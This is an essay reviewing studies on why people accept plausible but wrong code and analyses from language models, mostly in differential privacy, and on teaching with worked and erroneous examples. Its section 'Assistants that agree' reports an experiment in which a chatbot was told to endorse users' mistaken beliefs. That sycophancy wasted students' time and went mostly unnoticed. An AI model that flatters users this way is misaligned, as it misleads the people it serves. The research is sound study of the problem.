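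More recent evidence comes from Desfontaines, the privacy specialist who reviews such software for clients. Developing a feature with differential privacy used to require hiring a specialist for weeks or months before anyone knew whether the idea could work. Now non-experts can build a prototype with a language model, try out settings, and show colleagues the results. Every prototype he has reviewed had gaps that its author "had no chance to detect", and some could have had severe consequences. All the gaps were fixable, and none forced a client to abandon a project. Unlike the six novices, though, these clients had hired a specialist to check their work.

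### Easy use and correct use

Chu and colleagues left out privacy libraries, which supply tested code for adding noise and tracking the budget. Two studies from 2024 examine how people write private analyses with these libraries. Neither is about language models, but unlike the ChatGPT study, both let us compare tools that stop the user with tools that let the user proceed.

Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024), in *I inherently just trust that it works*, watched 17 data analysts calculate a differentially private average income, eight with OpenDP and nine with IBM's Diffprivlib. All were interested in differential privacy, and their knowledge of it ranged from slight to extensive. The researchers gave each analyst an unfamiliar library and balanced the two groups by experience rather than assigning people at random.

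| | OpenDP | Diffprivlib |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 9 |
| Average number of error messages | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| Average time on the task | 18.4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Correct at the first attempt | 8 | 3 |

The other six Diffprivlib users realized that something was wrong only when the researchers prompted them.

Much of the difference comes from one design decision. To calculate the sensitivity of an average income, the program needs a lower and an upper limit on incomes. If the programmer leaves these out, OpenDP stops with an error. Diffprivlib takes the limits from the raw data, prints a warning about privacy leakage and returns an answer. Five of its nine users got this warning, and two overlooked it until a researcher pointed it out. One analyst, D13, thought that the maximum in the data was "a pretty decent bound to set". That is true for accuracy, but taking a limit from the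 raw data breaks the privacy guarantee.

OpenDP's result of 8 out of 8 is a little less impressive than it looks, because two users needed significant help and none of the eight got beyond the first task. The most common error message was about mixing whole numbers with decimals, and users learned nothing about privacy from it. One user said, "At this point I'd have given up." Error messages also can't ensure that users respond well. A developer of one such library told the researchers that a data scientist who has to supply limits may just look up the minimum and maximum in the raw data and type them in. All the researchers work on differential privacy, and one develops one of the two libraries compared.

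A mistake inside Diffprivlib was even harder to notice. Its function for averaging data with gaps left blank entries out of the average but counted them when it set the noise. If half the entries are blank, the noise is half what it should be and the privacy loss is twice what the programmer asked for. None of the nine noticed the mistake when they first wrote their code. They saw a difference only after running a script from the researchers that plotted the results of many runs. Two then looked at the library's source code, and one of them found the cause.

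*Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners* (Ngong, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) compared four libraries. The 24 participants all knew Python and had done data analysis before. Three novices and three experts used each library. Participants had an hour for three tasks on a week of restaurant visits: counting the visits on each weekday, and finding the total and average time visitors spent there. The total privacy budget was ε = 1.2. Everyone got a handout on differential privacy and a tutorial for their library.

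| Library | Times users got stuck | Share resolved | Usability score (of 100) | Finished solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib | 31 | 87% | 64 | All wrong on the second and third tasks |
| Tumult Analytics | 43 | 88% | 58 | All correct |
| PipelineDP | 54 | 70% | 55 | Mostly correct |
| OpenDP | 79 | 28% | 38 | All correct, but nobody finished the second or third task |

Diffprivlib users got stuck least and gave their library the highest score. All six finished every task, but they broke differential privacy in the second and third by setting the sensitivity wrongly. The library gave no warning this time because the participants had calculated their totals with Pandas, a general data analysis library, and passed only those totals to Diffprivlib, which could not check how much one visitor might have contributed to them.

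The three experts in this group failed along with the novices. This may not conflict with the experts' success in the ChatGPT study, because none of the four short questions used to identify experts was about sensitivity. They covered the meaning of ε, adding up budgets, post-processing and the general purpose of differential privacy. Ngong and colleagues counted people as experts if they answered at least three correctly, and then confirmed this in an interview. One of these experts, E005, looked in the data for people who visited several times a day, found few, and set the sensitivity to 1. This was a mistake because sensitivity has to cover rare cases too, and because E005 used the raw data to choose it. The Diffprivlib group improved the most on the four questions, from 15 correct answers to 20 out of 24, in the same session in which all its members wrote programs that leaked.

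Noise can also hide ordinary bugs. An expert using PipelineDP labelled the weekdays with text where the program needed numbers, and every count came out as 0. The results were useless, although the mistake did not violate privacy. The expert took them for "very noisy" and moved on. In most data analysis a column of zeros would send people back to the code, but here they can attribute strange results to the noise that the method adds.

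Both studies are small, and Ngong and colleagues ran no statistical tests for that reason. In both, participants found Diffprivlib easier to use than OpenDP but committed more privacy violations with it. Ease of use can't be the whole cause, though, because Tumult Analytics came second for usability and every finished solution written with it was correct. It resembles Spark, a data analysis tool that many participants already knew, so they could work as they usually did on everything except privacy. The difference lies in who makes the privacy decisions. Diffprivlib assumes ε = 1 when the programmer doesn't set a privacy budget, the same value that ChatGPT gave to participants who had not asked for one. Tumult Analytics requires the programmer to set a total budget and a budget for each query.

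## Why do people accept plausible but wrong code and analyses?

Experiments in other fields suggest that the failures of the novices in the last section are not peculiar to privacy, though it is an unusually difficult subject. People also accepted wrong work from a language model in computer security, marketing, machine learning and introductory statistics. In two of the experiments, they did so even though the researchers paid a bonus for finding errors.

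### Early experiments

The first controlled experiment on beginners learning to program with a code generator had encouraging results. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues taught Python to 69 children and teenagers who had never written code as text. Half of them could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned a plain description into a program. Over 45 tasks, the Codex group completed 15% more and scored 1.8 times as high. After each task the learners had to change a program by hand, and both groups did this equally well. A week after the course, the Codex group did slightly better on tests taken without Codex, but the difference could have been due to chance.

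These learners were unlikely to keep a wrong program without realizing it was wrong, because the tasks were small and had clear answers, and instructors graded their code and gave feedback.

Security mistakes are easier to miss, because an insecure program can do everything its author asked for. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, mostly students. They randomly assigned 33 to work with a Codex assistant and 14 to work without one, and everyone could search the web. One task asked for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called `/safedir`. A function that only checks how the path begins will handle every ordinary request correctly, but it will also open `/safedir/../secrets`, where the two dots lead out of the folder.

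*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* reports that people with an AI assistant wrote insecure solutions more often than people without one on four of the five tasks. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. A workshop abstract of the paper adds that participants who trusted the assistant less and worked more on the wording of their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

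The size of the effect seems to depend on the task. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) summarizes an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues that found only 10% more security bugs in C programs written with an assistant. Perry and colleagues had mixed results on their one C task. Both experiments used versions of Codex that are now several generations old, so they can't show how insecure today's generated code is. The mismatch between confidence and correctness has more to do with the users, and later experiments tested it more directly.

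### Looking for errors and missing them

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development to find the shortcomings in eight analyses of a TV company's sales. A Llama model had written and run the code. Participants saw a plain-language account of the method and results, which the researchers had corrected wherever it did not match the code. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Before looking for shortcomings, participants had to restate each method in their own words. They earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

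The professionals caught none of the flaws consistently, and each missed some that could have led to a bad decision. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and half the participants noticed. Another looked for the causes of sudden peaks in sales but left out holidays, and most participants missed the omission. A third chose a sales model because its mean squared error was about 133,936,095. The square root of that is roughly 11,600, which could be a small error or one too large for the model to be useful, depending on the company's usual sales. The explanation did not include that figure.

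Programmers have trouble too, even with material much closer to their daily work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 people who knew Python, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that catches bugs by stopping the program if a stated condition is false. A wrong assertion can let bugs through or reject correct results. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

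Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If programmers with these rates reviewed 900 correct assertions and 100 wrong ones, they would catch 49 of the wrong ones and reject about 235 of the correct ones. A team that acted on their objections would spend most of its time on correct assertions.

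Learners run the same risk when the model is their teacher. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) describes an experiment at the Stevens Institute of Technology. Tiffany Li and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. The 177 learners could consult an online textbook or search the web. Every answer had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

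*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of correctly reporting a chatbot's error. Learners who met the errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. The paper calls its design quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. It also reports that unnoticed errors lowered learners' belief in their own ability.

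Some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button to report it, but if many more had noticed errors than reported them, the scores would have been higher. Even if everyone who noticed the errors did as well as the comparison group and everyone else got every problem wrong, at most half the learners can have noticed them.

### Missing knowledge

The most obvious explanation is that people can't judge an answer in a subject they don't know. Li told Stevens News that many learners checked the chatbot only when it contradicted something they already believed. This doesn't work for beginners, because they have few beliefs about the subject and some of those are wrong. Learners who knew less statistics at the start also lost more accuracy when they encountered the chatbot's errors.

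A smaller study found a very close link with knowledge. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight students free use of ChatGPT and a machine learning script meant to predict which people have high incomes. The researchers had introduced three problems into the script. They measured success by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the script finds most of the high earners and flags few other people. The faulty script scored 0.16, and the best possible repair scored about 0.32. The students' final scripts scored between 0 and 0.28, so some were worse than the original.

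The students' scores correlated at 0.93 with their results on a five-question machine learning quiz they took beforehand, though with eight people the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.99. Their ratings of their own experience did not predict their scores.

Students who knew more tended to form a theory and ask ChatGPT about it. Others asked "What is wrong with this code?" and followed the suggestions. ChatGPT sometimes answered such questions with more than ten possible fixes, and the students had trouble choosing among them. Four of the five best scorers directed the work themselves in at least half of their exchanges.

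General experience does not seem to help in the same way. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that years of programming, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions made people more accurate. People can also fail to use knowledge they already have. The marketing professionals presumably knew that holidays affect sales, but most did not think of it while reading about an unfamiliar statistical method. Virk and Liu conclude that the difficulty is in applying knowledge in a technical setting.

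Missing knowledge is therefore a well-supported cause, and it fits the contrast between novices and experts in the privacy study. But the evidence is correlational. None of these researchers taught people the missing knowledge and then retested them, and students who do well on a quiz may also be more careful or more patient.

### Errors that look right

One of the functions in the assertion experiment, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion for it was

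```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's result. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion picks both 1s out of the first list, compares [1] with [1, 1] and stops the program. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

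The function's documentation gives two examples, and the wrong assertion passes both because neither has a repeated number in its first list. To find the error, a programmer has to invent a case with a repeat, and has little reason to do so without already suspecting a fault. When Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud, most of those who used a counterexample did so to confirm a doubt they already had.

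Participants spotted errors more easily when the documentation listed a requirement that the assertion had dropped. When the assertion for a function that should accept only whole numbers left out that condition, 75% of them caught the error. Virk and Liu's business users, who had no list of requirements to compare the marketing analysis with, rarely noticed omissions. A private analysis that never clips is similar, since nothing in the code marks where the clipping should be.

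The average difference between 74% and 49% is reliable because the researchers chose which assertions were correct and balanced them across participants. Results varied a lot between functions, though. For one that matches parentheses, 82% of participants recognized the wrong assertion and only 18% the correct one. The reason for the average difference is less certain. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may lean towards accepting what an AI proposes, or that refuting a logical statement may take more thought than confirming one. The experiment included no assertions written by people, so it can't distinguish a bias towards AI from a general difficulty with logic.

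### Explanations, length and warnings

Assistants usually explain their code, but these explanations may not make errors easier to find. Kaufman and colleagues showed each assertion either alone or with a comment describing it, which could be exact, too strict, too loose or wrong. They had preregistered the prediction that comments would help, but comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact ones did not reliably help.

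People who read comments that left out part of what the assertion checked were more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99), but they judged fewer assertions correctly (54% against 63%). That drop in accuracy could be chance, although accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones. The evidence for this second difference is fairly weak because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for their number. The rise in confidence is better supported.

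Tone and fluency may also raise trust. Li points out that chatbots sound eloquent and confident. Learners with less trust in the statistics chatbot correctly reported its errors more often, and Perry and colleagues found a similar pattern in security code. Neither result shows that lower trust causes better checking, since people who know more may also trust less.

Changing the layout of an explanation had mixed effects. In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu divided the explanations into separate steps and, for half the tasks, listed two alternatives to every step. With separate steps alone, eight of nine people noticed that the pricing analysis had tried only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When alternatives were also listed, four of nine did. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, although the flaws had little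 to do with the alternatives. With nine people in each group, many of these differences could be due to chance.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes to the chatbot itself. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to consult other sources more. This makes sense if readers can find a gap in an argument by reading closely but have to look elsewhere to learn that a stated fact is false. Novices in the privacy study complained about long explanations. Shorter ones might have tired them less, but the novices would still have needed to know what sensitivity is.

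The other change made the chatbot express uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. A warning on every answer does not help learners decide which answers to doubt, so they can avoid errors only by relying less on the chatbot overall. They then lose its correct explanations too. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal has to be more credible, and that learners need a reason to keep working on the problem when they set the chatbot aside. The business users also had a standing warning that did not help them locate errors.

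### The effort of checking

Checking takes time, and outside an experiment nobody is paid a bonus for it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers, most of them at US universities. Each account described one recent task and how the researcher decided that the AI's output was acceptable. The table gives the share of usable accounts that mentioned each check.

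| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 53% |
| Inspecting the output | 23% |
| Reading the code | 19% |
| Looking at a plot | 16% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 9% |
| Comparing with a known result | 8% |
| Automated tests | 3% |
| Review by another person | 2% |

Researchers can check some results at a glance, such as whether the lines on a graph are thicker. But merging two datasets can go wrong without any visible sign, and in 26 of the 121 accounts of such data handling, respondents mentioned only running the code. One respondent said of programs, "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". A more careful respondent tested the code on two small files made so that the right answer was obvious. Even this test would miss a privacy mistake such as adding too little noise, because the answer would still be close to correct.

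Respondents' confidence in their checking was not detectably related to which checks they reported, or how many. It was more closely related to their trust in the tool (correlation 0.33) and their confidence that they could do the task alone (0.30). Respondents may have made checks they did not report, so the shares in the table are minimums and the survey could have missed a real link between checking and confidence. The accounts also date from summer 2025, when few of these researchers used agents that run and test their own code.

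In the assertion experiment, people who caught a wrong assertion had spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for people who accepted one. The extra time may have helped them find the error, or they may have suspected an error first and taken longer to confirm it. Lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, because the business users and the statistics learners could earn money by finding errors and still missed most of them. It probably matters more in ordinary work, where people with deadlines have a reason to move on.

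### Assistants that agree

The mistake can also come from the user. In the study of eight students, one asked ChatGPT for code to standardize the data, a step that the student's type of model doesn't need. ChatGPT supplied the code, and the student spent time on a fix that could not help. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an assistant's tendency to go along with its user's beliefs.

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured the harm this tendency can do. They built two chatbots on GPT-4.1. For both, a separate step compared the user's question with the answer key and identified any mistaken belief. They told one chatbot to support the user's beliefs whether or not they were right. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected mistaken ones. The two were about equally accurate when a question contained no mistaken belief.

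Each of 24 undergraduates tried to repair two faulty machine learning scripts, one with the correcting chatbot and one with the agreeing chatbot, and had 10 to 15 minutes per script. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They asked mistaken questions and relied on the chatbot equally often in both conditions. But they spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 3% with the correcting one.

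Before and after each task, the students rated how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the script was true. The correcting chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the agreeing one barely changed them. Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and twelve of those saw no difference between the two. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. Some students who did worse with the agreeing chatbot blamed their own questions.

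This experiment is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the same people used both chatbots and only the instructions differed. Two commercial assistants would probably differ by less, because the researchers told one chatbot to agree, gave the other hints from an answer key, and encouraged students to propose their own theories instead of asking open questions. The agreeing chatbot also gave worse technical answers to mistaken questions, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by reassurance from the harm done by bad advice.

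Correction does not always work either. One student was convinced that a model was not overfitting, or learning accidental details of its training data. When the correcting chatbot explained that the model was overfitting, the student ignored the suggested fix and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because the student believed it had been wrong.

### Developers who avoid what they cannot check

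Some people say they avoid the problem by choosing what to delegate to AI. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Most said that their decision to use AI depended more on whether they could check the result than on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. "I only use AI for things I already know how to do," one said. They gave it page layouts, simple database operations and automated tests, and kept architecture and business rules for themselves.

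This is the opposite of what the experiments would suggest, and it also differs from the survey of researchers. In that survey, people with less than about four years of programming experience tended to be more confident in the tool than in their own ability to do the task they described. The two groups do different work, and a junior developer whose code goes to a client may have more to lose from an error than a student exploring data.

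The interviews are self-reports, and there are reasons to doubt that the developers always act on what they say. Nearly all of them thought that AI makes people dependent, and nearly all denied that this applied to them. Most also valued AI for helping them beyond their own skills, for example with programming languages they had not yet mastered. Two described breaking the rule. One connected an app to Google Maps without understanding how, asked a colleague to review the code and still felt uneasy. The other let AI write a business rule for a financial project without mastering it. The client found an error in it, and the team had to reverse operations the software had already carried out.

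If the novices in the privacy study had followed the rule strictly and recognized that they couldn't check their programs, they wouldn't have handed them in. Recognizing this can be hard when the code is ordinary Python. A developer who groups, filters and counts data every day can follow each line of a private analysis, and may well think they already know how to do one.

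## What do worked examples and erroneous examples teach?

If people miss errors because they don't know the subject well enough, teaching it to them should help. Chu and colleagues based their training for privacy novices on worked examples and erroneous examples, two methods that researchers have tested mostly in school mathematics. A worked example is a solved problem that shows the learner an expert's steps and the reasons for them. An erroneous example is a deliberately flawed solution in which the learner must find, explain or fix the error.

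The restaurant program that publishes the share of long visits could serve as either kind of example. The worked version would include a note on how the noise scale follows from the five-visit limit and the split budget. The erroneous version would have a 1 where the 5 should be, and the learner would have to work out why that is wrong.

### How each method is supposed to work

The usual argument for worked examples comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2022) explain in *The influence of the order and congruency* that someone solving an unfamiliar problem has to keep comparing the current state with the goal and looking for a step that narrows the gap. A novice with a log of visits might try deleting names, rounding the result or adding a little noise, without being able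 to tell which of these helps. This search takes up most of the novice's attention, and even if it leads to an answer, the novice may not have learned a method that works on the next problem. A worked example supplies the steps, so the novice can concentrate on the reasons behind them.

The argument for erroneous examples is that readers can agree with every line of a correct example without thinking about it, but they cannot simply agree with a step they know to be wrong. To explain the error, they have to contrast the step with the right one and work out which rule applies and where it stops applying. Wesenberg and colleagues connect this to cascade theory, in which people learn by getting stuck, reflecting and repairing what they know. In cognitive load theory, getting stuck is largely wasted effort for a beginner, whereas in cascade theory it prompts the learning.

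Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking Learning by Examples through Reducing Misconceptions and Highlighting Procedures*, looked for evidence of these mechanisms in algebra students. Three groups studied different kinds of examples and a fourth solved problems. A drop in misconceptions accounted for the better conceptual scores of all three example groups. The group with incorrect examples also explained procedures more in terms of principles, and this accounted for its advantage over the other two example groups in solving problems. The analysis is correlational, so it can't prove that the better explanations caused the better scores.

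### The average effects

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effects from 55 studies and found that, on average, students given worked examples did better than students given more standard practice, such as solving problems. The average effect size (g), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, was 0.48. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, equates this to moving a student from the middle of the class to the 68th percentile. Most of the articles were about middle school students learning algebra or geometry.

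The average effect of erroneous examples is much smaller. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers and found g = 0.136, or about 5 percentile points.

Alemdag and colleagues compared erroneous examples with either correct examples or problem-solving, and their average of 0.136 combines the two comparisons. Students who study correct examples already have the advantage that the other meta-analysis measured, so a gain of 0.136 over them would be very good. The same gain over ordinary problem-solving would be small next to the gain from correct examples. The average alone doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth, so it would be a mistake to conclude that worked examples are three and a half times as good as erroneous ones.

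Barbieri and colleagues also found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect ones, alone or mixed with correct ones. These studies also differed in their learners, topics and tests, so the type of example may not be the cause. *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis with 49 studies, found no significant difference by type of example, but only seven of its 40 articles used incorrect examples. Individual effects in that version ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and about a fifth were negative, so a teacher who adopts worked examples can't count on the average effect.

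Experiments that tried both versions on similar students suggest the opposite. Wesenberg and colleagues list seven that compared a mixture of correct and erroneous examples with correct examples alone. The mixture did better in six, and the seventh found no significant difference. These experiments deserve more weight on this question than the comparison between studies, but the count doesn't show how large the benefits were, and journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

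*Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor* (2024) later tested 130 American students, from fourth to eleventh grade, who had just got a fraction problem wrong. Those who studied both correct and incorrect examples learned more than those who studied only one type. They also gave fewer high-confidence wrong answers, which the researchers took as signs of misconceptions. But students who solved problems and received corrective feedback did just as well on both measures as those who studied both types of example.

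Software can easily give corrective feedback on fractions by comparing each answer with a stored one. A novice writing a privacy-preserving analysis gets no such feedback, because the errors produce no warning. Examples may therefore be more useful for teaching privacy than this tie suggests, although the participants in the experiment were not learning anything similar.

### Who explains the error

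Alemdag and colleagues found that erroneous examples helped more when learners had to explain the error, or received an explanation of it, than when there was no explanation. For worked examples in general, however, Barbieri and colleagues found smaller effects in studies that prompted students to explain the solutions to themselves. These results could both be right if correct solutions in school algebra are clear enough that a prompt only adds work, while students learn nothing from a flawed solution when they can't tell what is wrong with it. Neither meta-analysis tested this possibility.

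Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students example programs with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. Syntactic errors are faults in the form of the code, such as a missing bracket, and semantic errors are faults in its logic or content, such as a loop that stops one step early. The students were fairly good at finding and correcting the syntactic errors, and those who corrected them learned more. They rarely detected the semantic errors, and including those errors had no effect on their learning.

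Learners therefore benefited from the type of error that a compiler or interpreter usually catches anyway. Privacy mistakes such as `sensitivity = 1` are almost all semantic, and a beginner who studies a program containing one without being told where it is will probably take the program for a correct example. Semantic errors may still be useful for teaching. The students mostly failed to find them, so the experiment can't show what they would have learned from one that somebody had pointed out and explained.

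Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from errors?*, tested one way to teach students to explain errors. They randomly assigned 91 medical students in a statistics course to two groups, both of which studied erroneous examples every week for ten weeks. Each example gave a question and a wrong answer, labelled as wrong, and students had to choose the right explanation of the error. Before the students began, the instructors reasoned aloud through the mistake in a simple erroneous example for one group, and demonstrated one or two correct solutions on the blackboard for the other.

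The group that had watched instructors reason about errors averaged 78.0 on the mid-term exam, against 74.3 for the other group. On the final exam, after several weeks without any erroneous examples, the averages were 77.5 and 72.5. Scores within each group varied so little that the five-point gap on the final is an effect size of about 1.3, nearly ten times the average that Alemdag and colleagues report.

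An effect this large in a single course calls for some caution. The same instructors taught both groups and knew which one was getting the special demonstration, so they may have taught that group with more enthusiasm. The researchers had expected the trained group to do better by putting more effort into monitoring its own understanding. Its members did report more effort, but this did not account for their higher scores. Because every student studied erroneous examples, the experiment tested the effect of the demonstration, which is easy to copy, and not whether erroneous examples are better than correct ones.

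### Confusion and later learning

If erroneous examples work because students get stuck on them, students who are more confused by them should learn more. Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues tested this in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, using records from 598 sixth-graders who had practised decimals on a computer. Half the material dealt with mistakes such as thinking that 0.625 is larger than 0.82, or that 0.899 is smaller than 0.8, because it has more digits. The rest covered two other common misconceptions. One group saw a fictional student's wrong answer, chose an explanation of the error and corrected it. The other group solved the same problems themselves. The software told both groups whether each step was right.

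Immediately after the lessons, the erroneous-example group averaged 67% and the problem-solving group 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. A week later, the averages were 73% and 68%, a reliable difference with an effect size of 0.27. The erroneous-example group improved reliably more on only one of the four misconceptions, the belief that decimals between 0 and 1 are less than zero.

The erroneous-example group was also more confused and frustrated. The researchers could not ask the students, so they trained an algorithm to detect confusion and frustration from the computer records. It estimated the average probability of either on a problem at 34% in that group and 25% in the other. In both groups, the more confused students scored lower, even after allowing for what they knew at the start. Richey and colleagues conclude that the erroneous-example group learned more despite their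 confusion, not because of it.

The measure of confusion is questionable because the algorithm relied most heavily on the number of wrong attempts. It therefore partly measured which students were making mistakes, and those students naturally do worse on a test. Problems with an erroneous example also had four or five steps, compared with two or three for the others, which gave students more chances to go wrong. The extra steps included more questions about why an answer was right or wrong, so the later benefit may come from the explaining, with the flawed answer mainly giving students something to explain.

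Students may not choose the method that teaches them more. In an earlier paper on part of these data, *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams and colleagues report that the problem-solving group was more satisfied with its materials.

The delay matters for judging a well-known negative result. In *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues built a similar tutor for fractions and found no difference between undergraduates who used it with erroneous examples and those who used it without them. The same team gives a fuller account in *Refuting Misconceptions* (Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues, 2020). The 75 students had 20 minutes to work through six problems and took the test immediately afterwards. Richey and colleagues also found no reliable difference on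 their immediate test, even after several days of practice.

The negative result is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The team calculated that the data were 2.8 times as likely if the two tutors were equally good as if one was better, which by the usual convention is only anecdotal evidence. Both groups improved, and both had hints and immediate feedback. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a few erroneous examples in a short session will produce a large immediate gain, but it gives no evidence about what the students would have remembered a week later.

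### What the learner already knows

Worked examples lose their advantage as learners gain expertise, and solving problems can be more effective for experienced learners. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. Wesenberg and colleagues explain it by the same theory that favours examples for beginners. Learners who already know the method don't have to search for it, so the example saves them no effort, and they tend to skim it. They need to practise until the steps become automatic.

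If the theory is right, an example of privacy-preserving analysis code for a data scientist who is new to privacy should cover the Python briefly and focus on why the program keeps five visits per customer.

Findings conflict on how prior knowledge affects learning from erroneous examples. Richey and colleagues describe an experiment by Große and Renkl in which a mixture of correct and erroneous examples helped students with high prior knowledge apply what they had learned to quite different problems. Students with less prior knowledge did worse with the mixture than with correct examples alone. According to Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, the weaker students in that experiment learned from erroneous examples only when the material highlighted the errors. The same paper describes a study by Heemsoth and Heinze in which sixth-graders had eleven lessons on fractions. Stronger students gained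 more from erroneous examples, and weaker students gained more from correct ones.

Adams and colleagues found no such split. Their software told students that the answer was wrong, offered a choice of explanations and made them correct it before continuing. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues describe another experiment, in which medical students with little knowledge learned from both correct and erroneous examples when these came with detailed feedback. The amount of help could explain much of the disagreement. Weaker students seem able to learn from an error once they know where it is and why it is wrong, but often can't work that out alone. In the fraction tutor, which gave this help, the weaker students improved by 5.6 points out of 18 with erroneous examples and 3.5 without, while the stronger ones improved by 1.0 with them and 2.0 without. That reversal narrowly missed statistical significance,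 and the stronger students had little room to improve because they started with nearly 15 points.

*The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, found that students learned no more from comparing incorrect examples directly with correct ones than from studying them in sequence. In one case, comparison was worse for some students, perhaps because two solutions were too much to take in at once.

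One compromise is to start with correct examples and introduce errors later. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, draws on a review of 40 studies to recommend a similar shift towards analysing errors as students gain expertise. Wesenberg and colleagues tested the order on 83 university students learning a system of arithmetic shortcuts and found that it made no difference to their scores. Students who saw the correct example first reported less mental strain, and less strain was associated with better scores. Those who saw the erroneous example first judged their own performance more accurately. For someone about to rely on code from a language model, knowing the limits of their knowledge could be as valuable as a slightly higher test score.

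### Solving problems and finding errors

Nearly all these experiments tested whether students could solve problems. The 40 articles that Clerjuste and colleagues reviewed usually measured the percentage of correct answers. Three counted errors, but only those that students made while solving problems themselves. A person checking generated code must instead decide whether an existing solution, whose approach they did not choose, contains a fault.

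Adams and colleagues came closer to measuring this. After the decimal lessons, students in the erroneous-example group were better at judging whether their own test answers were right, with an effect size of 0.49. That figure may be too high, since the same paper's effect of 0.62 on the delayed test fell to 0.27 in the larger set of records. The students were also checking their own work, so they at least knew how they had arrived at each answer.

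Finding a fault in someone else's reasoning can be hard even for people who know the material. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, gave three flawed solutions to 16 students at a leading Shanghai high school, eight with high mathematical ability and eight with average ability for the school. In one, the task was to find the smallest value of 1/x + 2/y when x and y are positive and add up to 1. The solution applied a standard inequality twice, correctly each time, to get about 5.66. But the two sides of the first inequality are equal only when x = y, and those of the second only when y = 2x. These conditions can't both hold, so the true minimum is higher, about 5.83.

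All eight high-ability students found this error, as did five of the others, but only two of the others could write a correct solution. On another task, only two of the eight average students found the fault. The error in the minimum problem resembles an overspent privacy budget, where each release can be fine on its own but the releases together break the program's guarantee. Luo and colleagues note that few studies examine how people check proofs. Their study measured an existing ability and did not try to teach it.

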